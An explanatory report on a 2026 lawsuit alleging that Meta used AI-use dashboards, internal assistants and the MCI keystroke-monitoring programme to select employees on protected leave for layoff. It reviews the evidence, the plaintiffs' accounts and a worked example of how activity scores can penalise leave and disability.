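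Some employees objected that the policy would penalise people in specialised jobs where the tools help little, and experienced workers who were used to other methods. Someone just back from leave is in a similar position, because she has missed several months in which the tools changed and her colleagues learned to use them. Her AI use may stay low for some weeks even with the same skill and effort. Excluding the weeks of leave from the calculation would not correct for this.

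### The token dashboards

In early April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard of AI use on the company's intranet. The employee named it "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's AI model, Claude. It used company data on more than 85,000 employees and listed the 250 who used the most tokens. High-ranking users earned titles such as "Token Legend" and "Cache Wizard". Neither Zuckerberg nor Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, was in the top 250.

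Employees used just over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The top user had 281 billion, about 400 times the average. Munis calculates that this person's use could have cost more than $1.4 million at the list price of the cheapest version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Token counts were a poor guide to anyone's work. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, spoke to a few engineers at Meta, who said that many of their colleagues ran an AI agent that consumed huge numbers of tokens and achieved little. They said that people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work, and that anyone in the company could confirm this by reading the prompts. One engineer linked some service outages to carelessly generated code. Gergely compares counting tokens to the old practice of judging programmers by lines of code, which they could increase by writing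 more than they needed.

This problem also exists outside Meta. An engineer at Microsoft, which has its own token dashboard, admitted to Gergely that they had inflated their count to avoid appearing to use too little AI. They asked an AI model questions that the documentation already answered and had it build features nobody intended to use. Shopify, an e-commerce company, renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and its head of engineering asks the heaviest users what they are working on.

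The leaderboard went offline within about two days of the report. Its creator said this was because people had shared its data outside the company. Meta told Fortune that the employee had taken it down by choice and that "Meta did not request this action". Meta also tracks token use through a separate, official dashboard for software engineers, according to The Information. eWeek also describes dashboards that track each team's adoption of AI tools and inform management.

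Claudeonomics was therefore a display of data that Meta already held. Without it, someone at the company could still have looked up an individual's total. No leaked document or company statement described in the press so far shows a manager using that total in a review, but senior executives saw heavy use as a good sign. Bosworth said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive", and added, "Keep doing it. No limit."

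How much leave lowers an employee's token count depends on the period the count covers. Someone on leave for an entire 30-day period would have a count near zero, but if she then returned and worked normally, her count for the next 30 days would not reflect her absence. A full-year count would include the effect of leave from many months earlier, but the effect would be smaller. The reports do not give the period covered by the official dashboard for engineers, so nobody outside Meta can tell whose leave would have affected its totals.

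### Metamate and the "second brain" agents

Meta's staff use Metamate, the internal assistant, for coding and other everyday work, and it is one of the tools managers are supposed to consider when judging employees' use of AI. According to eWeek, Meta also offers an "AI Performance Assistant" that combines Metamate with Google's Gemini to help employees draft performance reviews.

This gives Metamate a limited connection to performance reviews. Turning an employee's notes into paragraphs does not decide her rating, but it could have a small effect on it. If Metamate drew on records of recent work, it would have fewer to use for an employee who had been on leave, and her draft might be less detailed than her colleagues'. This is only a possibility, because public accounts of the tool do not explain what information it uses. The workers make a much stronger allegation, that Metamate helped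 to select people for layoff.

The "second brain" agents are harder to assess. In the complaint, quoted by ITPro, the workers call them "employee-trained". Finet's summary describes agents that use an employee's communications and documents to replicate what that person produces. A product manager's second brain might, for example, read her old planning documents and write the next one in her style.

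It is unclear how such an agent would be used to rate anyone. A program that can imitate an engineer's work is a tool, or perhaps a replacement, but it doesn't produce a score for the engineer. A company could mark people as dispensable when their agents perform well, but Finet's summary contains no allegation of that kind. If a company did use agents to rate employees, taking leave might reduce the material available to train an employee's agent. Whether this helped or hurt her would depend on whether the company regarded a capable agent as a credit to her or as a reason to let her go.

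According to Finet, the productivity score that the workers allege would also have drawn on mouse use and messages, and company devices would have captured all the data continuously. This allegation is the closest to how the public pictures the case, and the public evidence for it is the complaint.

### The Model Capability Initiative

On 21 April 2026 an AI research scientist at Meta posted a memo in an internal channel of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds the company's AI models. The memo introduced MCI, software that would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on a list of work applications and websites, and take occasional screenshots for context. It was meant to help AI models with things they still did badly, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. Employees could contribute "simply by doing their daily work".

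A day earlier, Bosworth had told staff that Meta would collect more internal data to build AI agents. He envisioned agents that would "primarily do the work" while people directed and reviewed them. The agents would learn from the moments when a person felt the need to step in. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, confirmed that MCI data would be among the inputs.

#### What it recorded, and from whom

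The programme covered full-time employees and contingent workers in the United States, on company computers but not on their phones. The list of applications included Gmail, Google Chat, Metamate and the code editor VS Code, according to Entrepreneur's *'This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable'*. Paul and Sterling of Reuters found from internal documents that by late May MCI was collecting data from more than 200 applications and websites.

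Meta did not install the software in Europe, where privacy law is stricter. But it acknowledged in a staff Q&A that MCI would record emails and messages that people abroad sent to US colleagues. Kleanthi Sardeli, a legal expert at the privacy group NOYB, told Reuters that this could breach the EU's data protection rules, which require a legal basis for processing personal data. One difficulty is that Meta collected the messages so that people could do their jobs, but would now be feeding them to an AI model. Meta told the Irish regulator that neither European employees' data nor the recording of screen content was part of the tool's "primary purpose".

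Staff learned of the programme through the memo and then through a pop-up on their laptops that asked them to enable it. The most popular comment under the announcement asked how to opt out, and Bosworth replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop". Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when employees worried that the tool could observe them in Gmail, he suggested that they might avoid checking personal email at work. It also reports that he said the project had completed a privacy review and, when employees asked what kind, answered, "the usual kind?"

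One employee used Claude to analyse MCI's log files and posted the results internally. She concluded that Meta had attached MCI to its existing data security software, which gave it access to much more than clicks, including code changes, the times a computer went to sleep and woke up, the addresses of websites visited and whatever people copied and pasted. She thought this was enough to build "a complete behavioral model" of how someone does a job. Other employees repeated the analysis and got the same results, according to Paul and Sterling. Dave Arnold, a Meta spokesperson, called the post's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but would not discuss its specific claims. The post later disappeared, and he would not say whether Meta had removed it.

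The disagreement matters because sleep and wake times, unlike clicks on a dropdown menu, are a plausible measure of how long someone works, and an AI model learning to use menus has little need of them. If the analysis was right, MCI had access to data suited to a productivity score, whatever Meta intended. The results held up when colleagues repeated the work, which supports the analysis. However, the colleagues were presumably reading the same kind of log and could have misinterpreted it in the same way.

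#### The assurance about performance reviews

Stone told Reuters on 21 April, when the programme launched, that Meta would use the data only to train models, and not for performance assessments. The company gave similar assurances to other outlets. Meta made this commitment almost three months before the workers sued, so it was not a response to their claims.

Meta also said in its question-and-answer document that it would "dissociate" MCI data from information that identified the employee, after which it could not look up or delete one person's data. If that is accurate, nobody could have used the stored data to score a named engineer without first working out whose data it was. This is the best technical argument against the idea that MCI data was used to compile the layoff list. It is also the easiest to test, because an expert with access to the databases could check whether the records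 carried a user name, a device number or anything else that could be traced to a person.

Removing the employee's name from a record may not make it anonymous, because its contents can still identify the employee, as a screenshot of an inbox or a signed email does. But identifying employees one record at a time would be a laborious way to rank thousands of them, and Meta had easier sources for a ranking, including its own review system.

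The assurance also covers only data that Meta collected through MCI. Meta had monitored activity on company machines in some form for years, a source told Business Insider, and the company itself presented MCI as an extension of existing monitoring. The workers allege a productivity score that included browser history, which was not among the inputs Meta announced for MCI. Security software often holds such data. Meta could have kept its promise about MCI and still used other records to assess people, though there is no public evidence that it did.

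Paul and Sterling observe that US workers have few protections against surveillance by their employers. Meta's staff had to rely largely on the company's word about how it would use the data.

### The petition, the controls and the pause

More than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the programme by early June, and the number later passed 1,800. They feared that MCI would record passwords, credit card details and immigration documents, and that Meta would use what it learned to build systems that replaced them. Employees also complained that the software drained laptop batteries and sent so much data that some people working from home used up their monthly internet allowance within days.

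Meta relaxed the tracking at the start of June. In a memo reported by TechCentral.ie, Stephane Kasriel, a vice president at Superintelligence Labs, acknowledged concerns about personal privacy and the wish for more control. His team had reduced the software's effect on laptops. Employees could now ask for an exemption or stop the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, for example while they filled in a medical form.

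Accounts differ on who could get the exemption. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* presents it as "a way out" for anyone who did not want to take part. Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) says that only some staff could request one, and Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request. The more cautious accounts fit better with the response of the petition's supporters, who said that the changes did not go far enough and demanded that Meta scrap MCI "entirely, immediately, forever".

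The people who later sued could not use the controls, which became available about two weeks after the layoff notices. Any of them who were at work in the United States between 21 April and 20 May had no general right to opt out.

On Monday 22 June, a Meta engineer reported in an internal security notice that databases of MCI data had been open to anyone in the company. Employees filled the internal forums with angry comments. Meta then suspended the programme, and told WIRED before it told its own staff, according to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said the company had "no indication at this time that any data was improperly accessed" by employees and was pausing the programme while it investigated.

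The exposed material included private conversations, transcriptions and performance data, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). HR Brew, citing the news site Quartz, reports that it also included one employee's tax and medical records. The data was exposed because Meta had set the access permissions too loosely, and no outside attacker was involved.

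The meaning of "performance data" is unclear from the published reports, so the term could mislead in a case about performance scores. MCI may only have taken a snapshot while a manager had a review open on the screen, in which case it copied an existing assessment. Or someone may have stored performance figures alongside the activity data, which would be much more significant for the workers. Either way, the contents were more personal than the launch memo's mention of dropdown menus had suggested, and they weaken the claim that Meta had separated the data from the people it came from.

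As far as is publicly known, MCI has not resumed. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), published on 15 September and based on Business Insider reporting, described it as still suspended two months after the halt. Meta said it had not permanently cancelled the programme and indicated that participation would be optional if it came back. The company has not explained how it used the data already gathered, or whether it trained any AI models on it. Proof of such training would support the purpose Meta gave in April but would not rule out a second use.

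### The systems side by side

In the table, "company statement" means Meta or a named spokesperson said it publicly. "Leaked" covers internal memos, documents and messages that reached the press, and reports from unnamed employees. "Complaint" means the description is based on the workers' allegations.

| System | What it records | Stated purpose | First known date | Has Meta acknowledged using it to evaluate staff? |
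|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance ratings before Checkpoint | Managers' ratings against goals, with 12% to 15% of a team in the lower groups (leaked) | To identify and remove low performers (leaked memo) | In use by the February 2025 cuts | Yes (company statement) |
| Checkpoint | One of four ratings, twice a year (leaked). AI adoption as the primary metric (complaint) | To simplify reviews and reward outstanding performance (company statement) | January 2026 | Yes (company statement), but not with AI adoption as the primary metric |
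| AI use in reviews | "AI-driven impact", as managers judge it (leaked) | To recognise people who speed up the move to AI (leaked message) | Announced in 2025, in force in 2026 | Yes, to its own staff (leaked message) |
| Claudeonomics leaderboard | Tokens used by each employee over 30 days (leaked) | A "fun way" to look at tokens, according to its creator (leaked) | April 2026, offline within days | No |
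| Official token and adoption dashboards | Engineers' token use, and use of AI tools by team (leaked) | To inform management (press account) | Team dashboards by February 2026, engineers' dashboard by April | No |
| Metamate | Employees' requests to an AI assistant | To help with coding and other work, including drafting reviews (press account) | By February 2026 | Not as a source of scores. Its use in selecting people for layoff is an allegation (complaint) |
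| "Second brain" agents | An employee's communications and documents (complaint) | To replicate the employee's output (complaint) | July 2026, in the complaint | No |
| Productivity score | Keystrokes, mouse and screen activity, browser history, messages and email (complaint) | To rate productivity (complaint) | July 2026, in the complaint | No |
| Model Capability Initiative | Keystrokes, mouse movements, clicks and some screen content (company statement). Code changes, sleep and wake times, and copied text (leaked analysis, which Meta disputes) | To train AI models (company statement) | 21 April 2026, paused on 22 June | No. Meta said that it would not do so (company statement) |

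## The May 2026 layoffs and what the July complaint alleges

On 20 May 2026, a month after Meta launched its keystroke programme, it sent layoff notices to nearly 8,000 people. It had announced the cuts earlier in the year and planned more for later, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Used AI to Target Workers With Medical Conditions for Layoffs* (2026).

More than 70% of the jobs cut were in three American regions. State notices listed 3,196 layoffs in the Bay Area, 1,395 around Seattle and 1,160 in Manhattan, according to Disability Scoop's *Meta Accused Of Using AI To Target Workers With Disabilities For Layoff* (2026).

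Meta's cuts varied by office. In May it told up to 350 of its roughly 1,800 employees in Ireland that their jobs were at risk, according to the columnist Marie Boran in *When does human approval become merely decorative?* That is about 19% of them, whereas a flat 10% cut would have affected 180 people. Such differences complicate any comparison of layoff rates. If leave-takers were concentrated in the teams that Meta cut most, they would lose their jobs at a higher rate even if the selection ignored leave. A fair test would compare people in the same teams and locations.

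Meta said it needed to run more efficiently and "offset the other investments we're making", by which it meant AI. It also moved 7,000 employees into AI-related roles and removed layers of management, according to the Miami Herald's *Former employees accuse Meta of using AI to target workers on leave*. The workers respond in their complaint that Meta had just reported record revenue. They add, in a passage reproduced in eDiscovery Today's *Meta's Layoff Decisions for AI, by AI and Because of AI* (2026), that it had committed $125 billion to $145 billion to AI for 2026, more than double its 2025 spending. This point does little for the workers, because a profitable company can lawfully lay people off. But Meta's stated reason for cutting jobs doesn't explain why it chose these employees, which is what the lawsuit is about.

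A company can lay people off by abolishing a whole team, in which case individual scores don't matter, or by cutting some members of a team that will continue. In the second case it must compare the members, and a rating or an activity metric could determine who is dismissed. Meta told at least one of the plaintiffs that it had eliminated her role. It also had to decide which employees to move into AI work and which to dismiss, and it has not publicly explained how it made those decisions.

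### From activity data to the layoff list

In the most widely quoted passage of their 71-page complaint, the workers in *Does 1 Through 26 v. Meta Platforms* allege that Meta used its internal systems "to score, rank, and select employees for inclusion on the list". They name Metamate, the "second brain" agents, keystroke and activity data, token-use dashboards, and "algorithmically assisted performance ranking and calibration". In calibration, managers typically compare ratings across teams and adjust them.

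On the workers' account, an engineer just back from four months of parental leave would get a low score because Meta's systems had recorded few code changes and little AI use for her. That score would rank her near the bottom of her group and put her on the layoff list. Quartz (2026) summarises the allegation in much the same way. The workers also allege that Meta's dashboards sorted employees by AI adoption, with labels such as "AI Native", "AI First" and "AI Enabled", a system in which someone on leave could hardly move up.

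The workers describe the inputs to the selection process in much more detail than how the process worked. They list AI use, code changes, performance ratings and output, but the Miami Herald points out that they give no formula or weights. News accounts of the complaint disagree about what each system did. Disability Scoop attributes the tracking of employees' documents and correspondence to Metamate, while Wiessner attributes it to the second brain. Workers who never saw the selection process probably could not be much more precise. But in arbitration, each will need to show how her own name got onto the list.

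The complaint also gives no figures for its claim that Meta "disproportionately" selected people who had taken leave, and the Miami Herald found no full statistical analysis of selection rates in it. The workers do cite an earlier lawsuit that makes such a comparison by age. Nicola Franché, a former employee who sued in March, alleges that Meta was 2.5 times as likely to dismiss workers over 50 as younger ones, according to Ynetnews' *Fired a day before her water broke*. A similar figure for leave-takers would make the workers' case much stronger.

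#### Inputs not adjusted for leave

The workers allege that the inputs "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone on protected leave. This is true of running totals, such as tokens used or code changes made, but less true of performance ratings, because a manager can rate the eight months an employee worked and ignore the four she missed. For ratings, the workers would have to show that managers or software counted the months of leave.

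They also allege that Meta did not "neutralise" the inputs for leave, in a passage quoted in HRD's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*. This is their strongest objection, because an unadjusted total can turn leave into a negative factor. They also object that Meta did not exclude leave-takers from the pool of layoff candidates. The FMLA does not require that, and excluding them would have shifted the cuts onto their colleagues. Finally, they say Meta should have stopped to review cases individually, without regard to leave or accommodations.

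The law firm Hinckley Allen describes the fault differently in *Meta's AI Layoff Lawsuit* (2026), writing that scores fell because Meta did not pause its monitoring during protected leave. But pausing the monitoring would not have helped, because an unused laptop produces no keystrokes whether or not it is monitored. Meta would have needed to exclude the weeks of leave from the calculation.

#### The claim about Checkpoint scores

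Employees' Checkpoint scores reportedly fell after leave or holiday. According to Finet, the workers blame the system's failure to account for excused absences.

The timing of this claim is puzzling, because a drop requires an earlier score and probably nobody had two full Checkpoint ratings by 20 May. Meta announced Checkpoint in January 2026, and the system has only two review cycles a year. The employees may have been comparing a Checkpoint rating with one from the old system, which used a different scale. Or Checkpoint may have displayed another score that updated more often, perhaps for AI use. Such a score would help the workers' case more, because it could fall during a few weeks' absence and Meta would probably have records of each change.

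Ynetnews quotes the workers as calling AI adoption a "core evaluation metric" in Checkpoint. That description is more believable than the claim that AI adoption was the primary metric, because it is close to what Meta had told its staff.

### The 26 plaintiffs

ABC News gives a partial breakdown of the plaintiffs by type of leave:

| Leave | Plaintiffs |
|---|---|
| Maternity or other pregnancy-related leave | 8 women |
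| Parental leave | 4 men |
| Care of a family member, then bereavement leave | 1 woman |
| Not broken down, but including medical leave | 13 |

The first two rows add up to 12 people. This fits Ynetnews's report that nearly half the plaintiffs say they lost their jobs shortly before, during or after maternity or parental leave.

Sources differ on whether all 26 took leave. ABC News reports that each of them did. The Next Web reports that each had taken, requested or received approval for leave in the past 24 months, and Hinckley Allen writes that each either took leave or requested a disability accommodation. An employee who requested leave but never took it has no gap in her activity data, so the theory about unadjusted scores cannot explain her selection. She would need other evidence, such as a manager's reaction to her request.

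#### The scientist

One plaintiff, a scientist, was on approved leave before giving birth when Meta told her it had eliminated her role. Her water broke the next day, and she gave birth the day after that, according to HRD. Hinckley Allen says the notice came two days before her due date, which may be a mistake.

Headlines have focused on her story, but the timing is weak evidence. Meta sent all the notices on the same day, and some of the nearly 8,000 recipients were likely to be about to have a baby. Published accounts of her case mention neither a low score nor a hostile remark, so they do not yet suggest that either a score or a manager was responsible for her layoff.

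#### The engineer

An engineer alleges that his manager lowered his rating because of "broken time", a period when an injury kept him from working. HRD reports that the manager used the phrase and tied the rating directly to it.

In this account, the engineer's manager gave his absence as the reason for his rating. If the rating contributed to his layoff, the case resembles *Xin Liu v. Amway*, in which one manager scored Liu while she was on leave and another relied on the score to dismiss her. The manager's stated reason may give the engineer better evidence than Liu had. He would still have to show that the law protected his time off and that whoever chose him for layoff used the rating.

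#### The demoted manager

Meta demoted a manager after a medical leave and chose him for layoff during a second one, according to ESG Dive, a trade news site. Boran writes that the layoff came sixteen days into that second leave. HRD describes the performance review of a man who seems to be the same manager, which records that his demotion "followed his return from medical leave".

The account suggests that a manager was responsible, because a person normally decides on a demotion and no published version of the account mentions an activity score. In the review, "followed" could mean that the leave caused the demotion or just that it came first. Either way, a company document that mentions medical leave when explaining a demotion would be awkward for Meta, and the reviewer could be asked in arbitration why the leave was mentioned.

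#### The man warned against taking leave

According to ABC News, one man disclosed a serious health condition, and Meta's own provider approved his leave. He alleges that a manager then warned him that taking it would get him selected for the coming layoffs. HRD gives more detail about what appears to be the same conversation. The manager allegedly said that applying for leave "will definitely" lead to termination, then proposed a "win-win" in which the employee would drop the leave in return for a letter praising his performance. The manager allegedly would not put the threat in writing because he wanted to "avoid a paper trail".

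This account implicates only a manager. If an arbitrator believes it, the man could have a good claim for interference with his leave without proving anything about software. But the manager allegedly refused to write anything down, so the arbitrator may have only the man's word against the manager's.

#### The woman whose AI-adoption score fell

Another plaintiff alleges that her AI-adoption score dropped after her leave. According to Holland & Hart, she says the system treated her time away as a gap instead of excluding it from the measurement period.

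Hers is the only one of the five accounts that relies on a score alone. Meta should be able to check her claim fairly easily by seeing whether the calculation divided her AI use by all the weeks in the period or only by the weeks she worked. She would then have to connect the score to her layoff.

#### Managers and software

The workers allege in the complaint that Meta did not build the layoff list "through the considered judgment of managers who knew the work". Yet managers are central to the accounts of the engineer, the demoted manager and the man warned against taking leave. Unless he was bluffing, a manager who said that applying for leave would "definitely" end in dismissal must have had a say in the list or known how Meta was compiling it.

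Both theories could be true. Software could have used a manager's unfair rating to rank employees, and the plaintiffs may have lost their jobs in different ways. They will arbitrate separately, and the negative-factor rule applies whether a person or a program counted the leave against an employee. But the most detailed stories fit a familiar kind of leave case better than the claim that AI chose whom to dismiss.

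### The keystroke allegation and the dates

The layoff notices went out 29 days after the internal memo of 21 April that introduced the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). If recording began on the day of the memo, Meta had 21 working days of data when it sent the notices. It must have finished the layoff list some time before that, so the usable period was probably shorter.

The plaintiffs' leave, by contrast, goes back as far as 24 months. Four weeks is about 4% of that period. The table shows which records could contain a gap because of someone's leave, depending on when she took it, but not whether Meta used any of them.

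| When the employee was on leave | MCI data from 21 April 2026 | A total for January to May 2026 | A total for the 12 months to May 2026 | Ratings or code changes over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Autumn 2025 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| February and March 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

MCI data could therefore have penalised leave only for people who were away in late April or May, as at least two of the plaintiffs were. The scientist was on leave when her notice came, though published accounts do not give the date she stopped work. If the demoted manager was sixteen days into his leave on 20 May, he left on Monday 4 May and missed 12 of the 21 working days. But if Meta had settled the list by the time he left, his keystroke record would have had no gap. The data could also have hurt someone who was not on leave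 but whose disability slows her typing.

Ireland gives another reason to doubt that the selection depended on MCI. Meta did not install the software in Europe, but it still identified Irish jobs to cut in the same month. It must have done this without keystroke data from MCI, although it may have used a different process in the United States.

Under the workers' account, recording could have begun before the memo. According to HRD's summary, they allege that Meta deployed a monitoring programme that it "later announced internally" as MCI. The Next Web dates the deployment only to "earlier in 2026". An earlier start would have given Meta more data than the public dates suggest, but even a start on 1 January would have given it only about 20 weeks of data before the layoffs, none of it covering leave that ended in 2025. The workers also allege that the programme captured browser history, messages,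 email and location, and in some cases voice and video, which is more than Meta described when it announced MCI.

#### Older activity records

The workers cite other records besides MCI. The code changes they list among the inputs are the clearest example of an older record, because software companies normally keep a dated history of every change to their code. That history would show a gap for an engineer who was on leave in 2024. Performance ratings also go back years, and a rating that a manager lowered because of leave stays low after the employee returns.

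It is less clear how far back the alleged productivity score goes. If all of its inputs came from MCI, the score has the same four-week limit. If some, such as browser history, came from the security software Meta was already running, it could go back much further. Published accounts of the complaint do not settle this, and the start date of the score's data would be one of the most useful facts for the workers to obtain.

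The layoffs could therefore have penalised employees for taking leave even if MCI played no part in them. A plaintiff who took leave in 2024 or 2025 would do better to ask for her ratings and code history than for her keystroke records.

#### Data for building AI tools

The workers also allege that Meta used the monitoring data to build AI tools, including in a new engineering organisation to which it required employees to move, according to The Next Web. This allegation is consistent with the purpose Meta gave for MCI. Boran recounts that Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told staff the models would learn from watching the company's own engineers because their average intelligence was significantly higher than what Meta could find elsewhere.

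Both sides agree that Meta wanted the activity data for AI. Meta could still have used it to choose whom to lay off, as the workers allege, but a large monitoring programme just before a layoff is less suspicious when the data had another use. The workers therefore need separate evidence that anyone used the data to assess staff.

In theory, the data could also have influenced the layoff selection indirectly, if Meta trained Metamate or the second-brain agents on it and then used them to rank employees. Four weeks would have been very little time to collect the data, train a tool and rank thousands of people. This would be more plausible if the data were older.

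### The claims and the relief sought

The complaint contains 21 counts, according to HRD. The Miami Herald groups the counts by subject but cites only the first 18, and it does not list Pennsylvania among the states whose laws the workers invoke. The table combines the two accounts, and its last column shows whether a worker could win without proving that software played a part.

| Subject | Main laws | Allegation | Could a worker win without proving that software was involved? |
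|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and family leave | FMLA, California Family Rights Act | Meta interfered with leave, counted it as a negative factor and retaliated | Yes, for example if a manager's rating counted the leave |
| Sex and pregnancy | Title VII, Pregnancy Discrimination Act | Meta discriminated deliberately, and its process had a disparate impact on women and caregivers | Yes, but the disparate-impact claim requires an identifiable practice |
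| Disability and accommodation | Americans with Disabilities Act, Pregnant Workers Fairness Act | Meta discriminated, retaliated and failed to provide accommodations | Yes |
| California's automated-decision rules | Regulations under the Fair Employment and Housing Act | Neutral algorithmic inputs led to discriminatory results | No, an automated system must at least have helped people decide |
| Other state and local laws | Laws of California, Washington, New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania, Florida, New York City and Washington, D.C. | Meta violated civil rights or leave laws | Depends on the law |

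The workers also allege that Meta broke California and New York City rules by failing to test its systems for bias. This is one of their weaker claims, because the New York City law does not cover layoffs and California may not require testing.

The workers ask the court for limited relief, a preliminary injunction that would stop Meta from completing their terminations until an independent audit of the layoff selection is finished and arbitrators have decided their individual claims. The order would preserve each worker's job, protected leave or both. The date of the first separations, 22 July, was about two months after the scientist gave birth, when a new mother might well still be on leave.

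The plaintiffs do not seek damages in this lawsuit or relief for everyone Meta laid off, because their agreements require individual claims to go to arbitration. Only an arbitrator could award them back pay or lost shares.

The plaintiffs also want Meta to preserve all data, models and documents related to the layoffs and to "the algorithmically assisted selection process". A dashboard that shows only the last 30 days of token use, for instance, may no longer show what a director saw in May unless someone saved a copy. California's four-year retention rule may not help plaintiffs who worked outside the state.

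## How an activity score can penalise leave, pregnancy and disability

Meta has not published a formula or weights for choosing whom to lay off, and the workers' complaint does not include any, so a worked example has to use invented numbers. It can show how much a leave might lower someone's score and which corrections would undo that drop, but not what Meta did.

### A worked example

Suppose a company reviews its engineers over 26 weeks. Anna and Ben each produce 100 units of work in every week they are at work, but Anna takes 12 weeks of protected leave. Ben's total is 2,600 units and Anna's is 1,400. If the company scores engineers in proportion to their totals, with 100 points for 2,600 units, Ben scores 100 and Anna scores 54, although they work at the same pace.

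Most companies would not rank people on output alone. Suppose that this one combines a manager's rating (with a weight of 0.5), output (0.3) and AI use (0.2), each on a scale of 0 to 100. Anna's manager gives her 80. She used no AI tools during her leave, so her AI-use score is also 54. Her combined score is

0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 54 + 0.2 × 54 = 67.

Carl worked all 26 weeks. He has a rating of 70 and scores 90 each for output and AI use, for a combined score of 80. He ranks well above Anna, even though he has a lower rating and produces less in a week. If the company removes the leave from the calculation, Anna's output and AI-use scores rise to 100 and her combined score rises to 90, so she ranks above Carl.

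The leave lowered Anna's score by 23 points. This is the weight on activity (0.5) times the share of the period she missed (12 weeks out of 26, or 46%) times the score she would otherwise have had (100). The penalty shrinks if the company gives activity less weight. Anna falls behind Carl once output and AI use together count for more than about 22% of the combined score. A longer review period also reduces the penalty. The same leave lowers her score by about 12 points over one year, which still leaves her just behind Carl, and by 6 points over two years, which no longer puts her behind him.

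A more typical leave can also change the ranking. *Employee and Worksite Perspectives of the FMLA* (Brown, Herr and colleagues, 2020) puts the average leave for a reason covered by the Family and Medical Leave Act at 28 working days, based on a 2018 survey. In a 26-week period, a leave of that length would lower Anna's score by 11 points to 79, one point below Carl's.

Leave can also lower the manager's rating, and correcting the activity data does not fix that. Suppose Anna's manager gives her 55 instead of 80 because she finished fewer projects than her colleagues. Even after her output and AI use are fully corrected, she scores 77.5 and stays behind Carl. The engineer who says his manager lowered his rating for "broken time" describes this kind of penalty.

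### Where dividing by weeks worked fails

The simplest correction is to divide each total by the number of weeks the person worked, which gives Anna and Ben the same 100 units a week. In an example in *Employer-Provided Leave and the Americans with Disabilities Act* (2016), the EEOC similarly says that a supervisor should judge an employee who took three months of disability leave on her productivity in the months she worked.

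The correction works less well if Anna is slow to get going again. Suppose she produces only 60 units a week in her first four weeks back, while she catches up on what has changed. Her total for the 14 weeks is 1,240 units, or 89 per week worked. On output alone she now ranks just below Carl, who averages 90, although she has produced more than him every week since she settled in. A measure that covered only her first month back would put her average at 60.

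A slow return from leave could explain some of the alleged drops in Checkpoint scores, even if Checkpoint had excluded every day of the leave itself. Such a drop is harder to challenge legally, because an employer can generally hold people to its usual standards while they are at work.

Dividing output by weeks worked does not correct for part-week absences. Dee takes every Friday off for medical treatment. On each of the other four days she produces 20 units, the same as Anna and Ben, so her weekly output is 80 units. Because she works every week, the company would have to divide by days or hours to account for her absences. Brown and colleagues found that people took leave in separate pieces much more often for their own illness (47%) than for a new child (13%). Dividing by whole weeks therefore suits new parents better than people who are ill.

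Eve takes no leave, but a hand injury prevents her from typing much. She dictates her code and finishes as much of it as Anna does in a normal week. If the company measures output by keystrokes, and Eve types a fifth as much as her colleagues, her output score is 20. With a rating of 80 and an AI-use score of 100, she gets a combined score of 66, about the same as Anna's uncorrected score. The company can't correct Eve's score by removing absences, because she has none. It would have to count her finished code instead of her keystrokes.

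The EEOC's *Applying Performance and Conduct Standards to Employees with Disabilities* supports Eve. It says that someone who must use an alternative method because of a disability "must be evaluated accordingly". One of its examples is a deaf trainer who speaks through a sign language interpreter. Her supervisor usually judges trainers partly on how they use their voices, but he can judge her on her words, facial expressions and body language. It also lets employers set the same production standard for everyone in a job, such as 30 investigations a year. On that reasoning, the company can require Eve to finish as much code as her colleagues but should not require her to type as much.

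In the complaint, quoted by Fortune (2026), the workers also object to scores that penalise anyone "whose output is reduced by a disability". This is a harder case than Eve's, because Eve's output is not reduced. In another EEOC example, an employee's medical problems lower the quantity and quality of her work, and she does not ask for an accommodation. Her supervisor can lower her rating from "above average" to "average".

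The table compares these cases. Everyone in it has a rating of 80 and finishes 100 units in a normal full week. Carl scores 80 under every method.

| Employee | Combined score from raw totals | After dividing by weeks worked | What else would bring it to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, 12 weeks of leave | 67 | 90 | Nothing |
| Anna, with a slow return | 64 | 84 | Leaving out her first four weeks back |
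| Dee, one day off each week | 80 | 80 | Dividing by days worked |
| Eve, who dictates | 66 | 66 | Counting finished work instead of keystrokes |

### Other remedies and their costs to colleagues

Ben could object to a weekly rate because it is 100 for both him and Anna, even though he produced 1,200 more units over the half-year. He also kept up his pace for 26 weeks without a long break, and he may have answered questions about her projects while she was away, which a count of his own code would not show. These are good arguments for paying Ben a larger bonus, but weaker ones for laying off Anna. A company choosing whom to keep mainly needs to know how well each person will work in future, and her pace is a better guide to that than her total.

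The company could compare the whole team over only the 14 weeks when Anna was at work, instead of using a rate. This avoids comparing her busy spring with someone else's quiet winter, but it discards 12 weeks of everyone else's work. If Carl finished his best project in those weeks, he could fairly complain that the company ignored it because a colleague was on leave.

Both methods judge Anna on a short record, which leaves more to chance. Suppose each engineer's weekly output typically varies by 30 units for reasons unrelated to ability. An average over 26 weeks will then typically be off by about 6 units, and an average over 14 weeks by about 8. People with short records will therefore appear more often at both the top and the bottom of the ranking. Only the bottom matters in a layoff, so people who took leave could still be at a slight disadvantage even if the correction is right on average.

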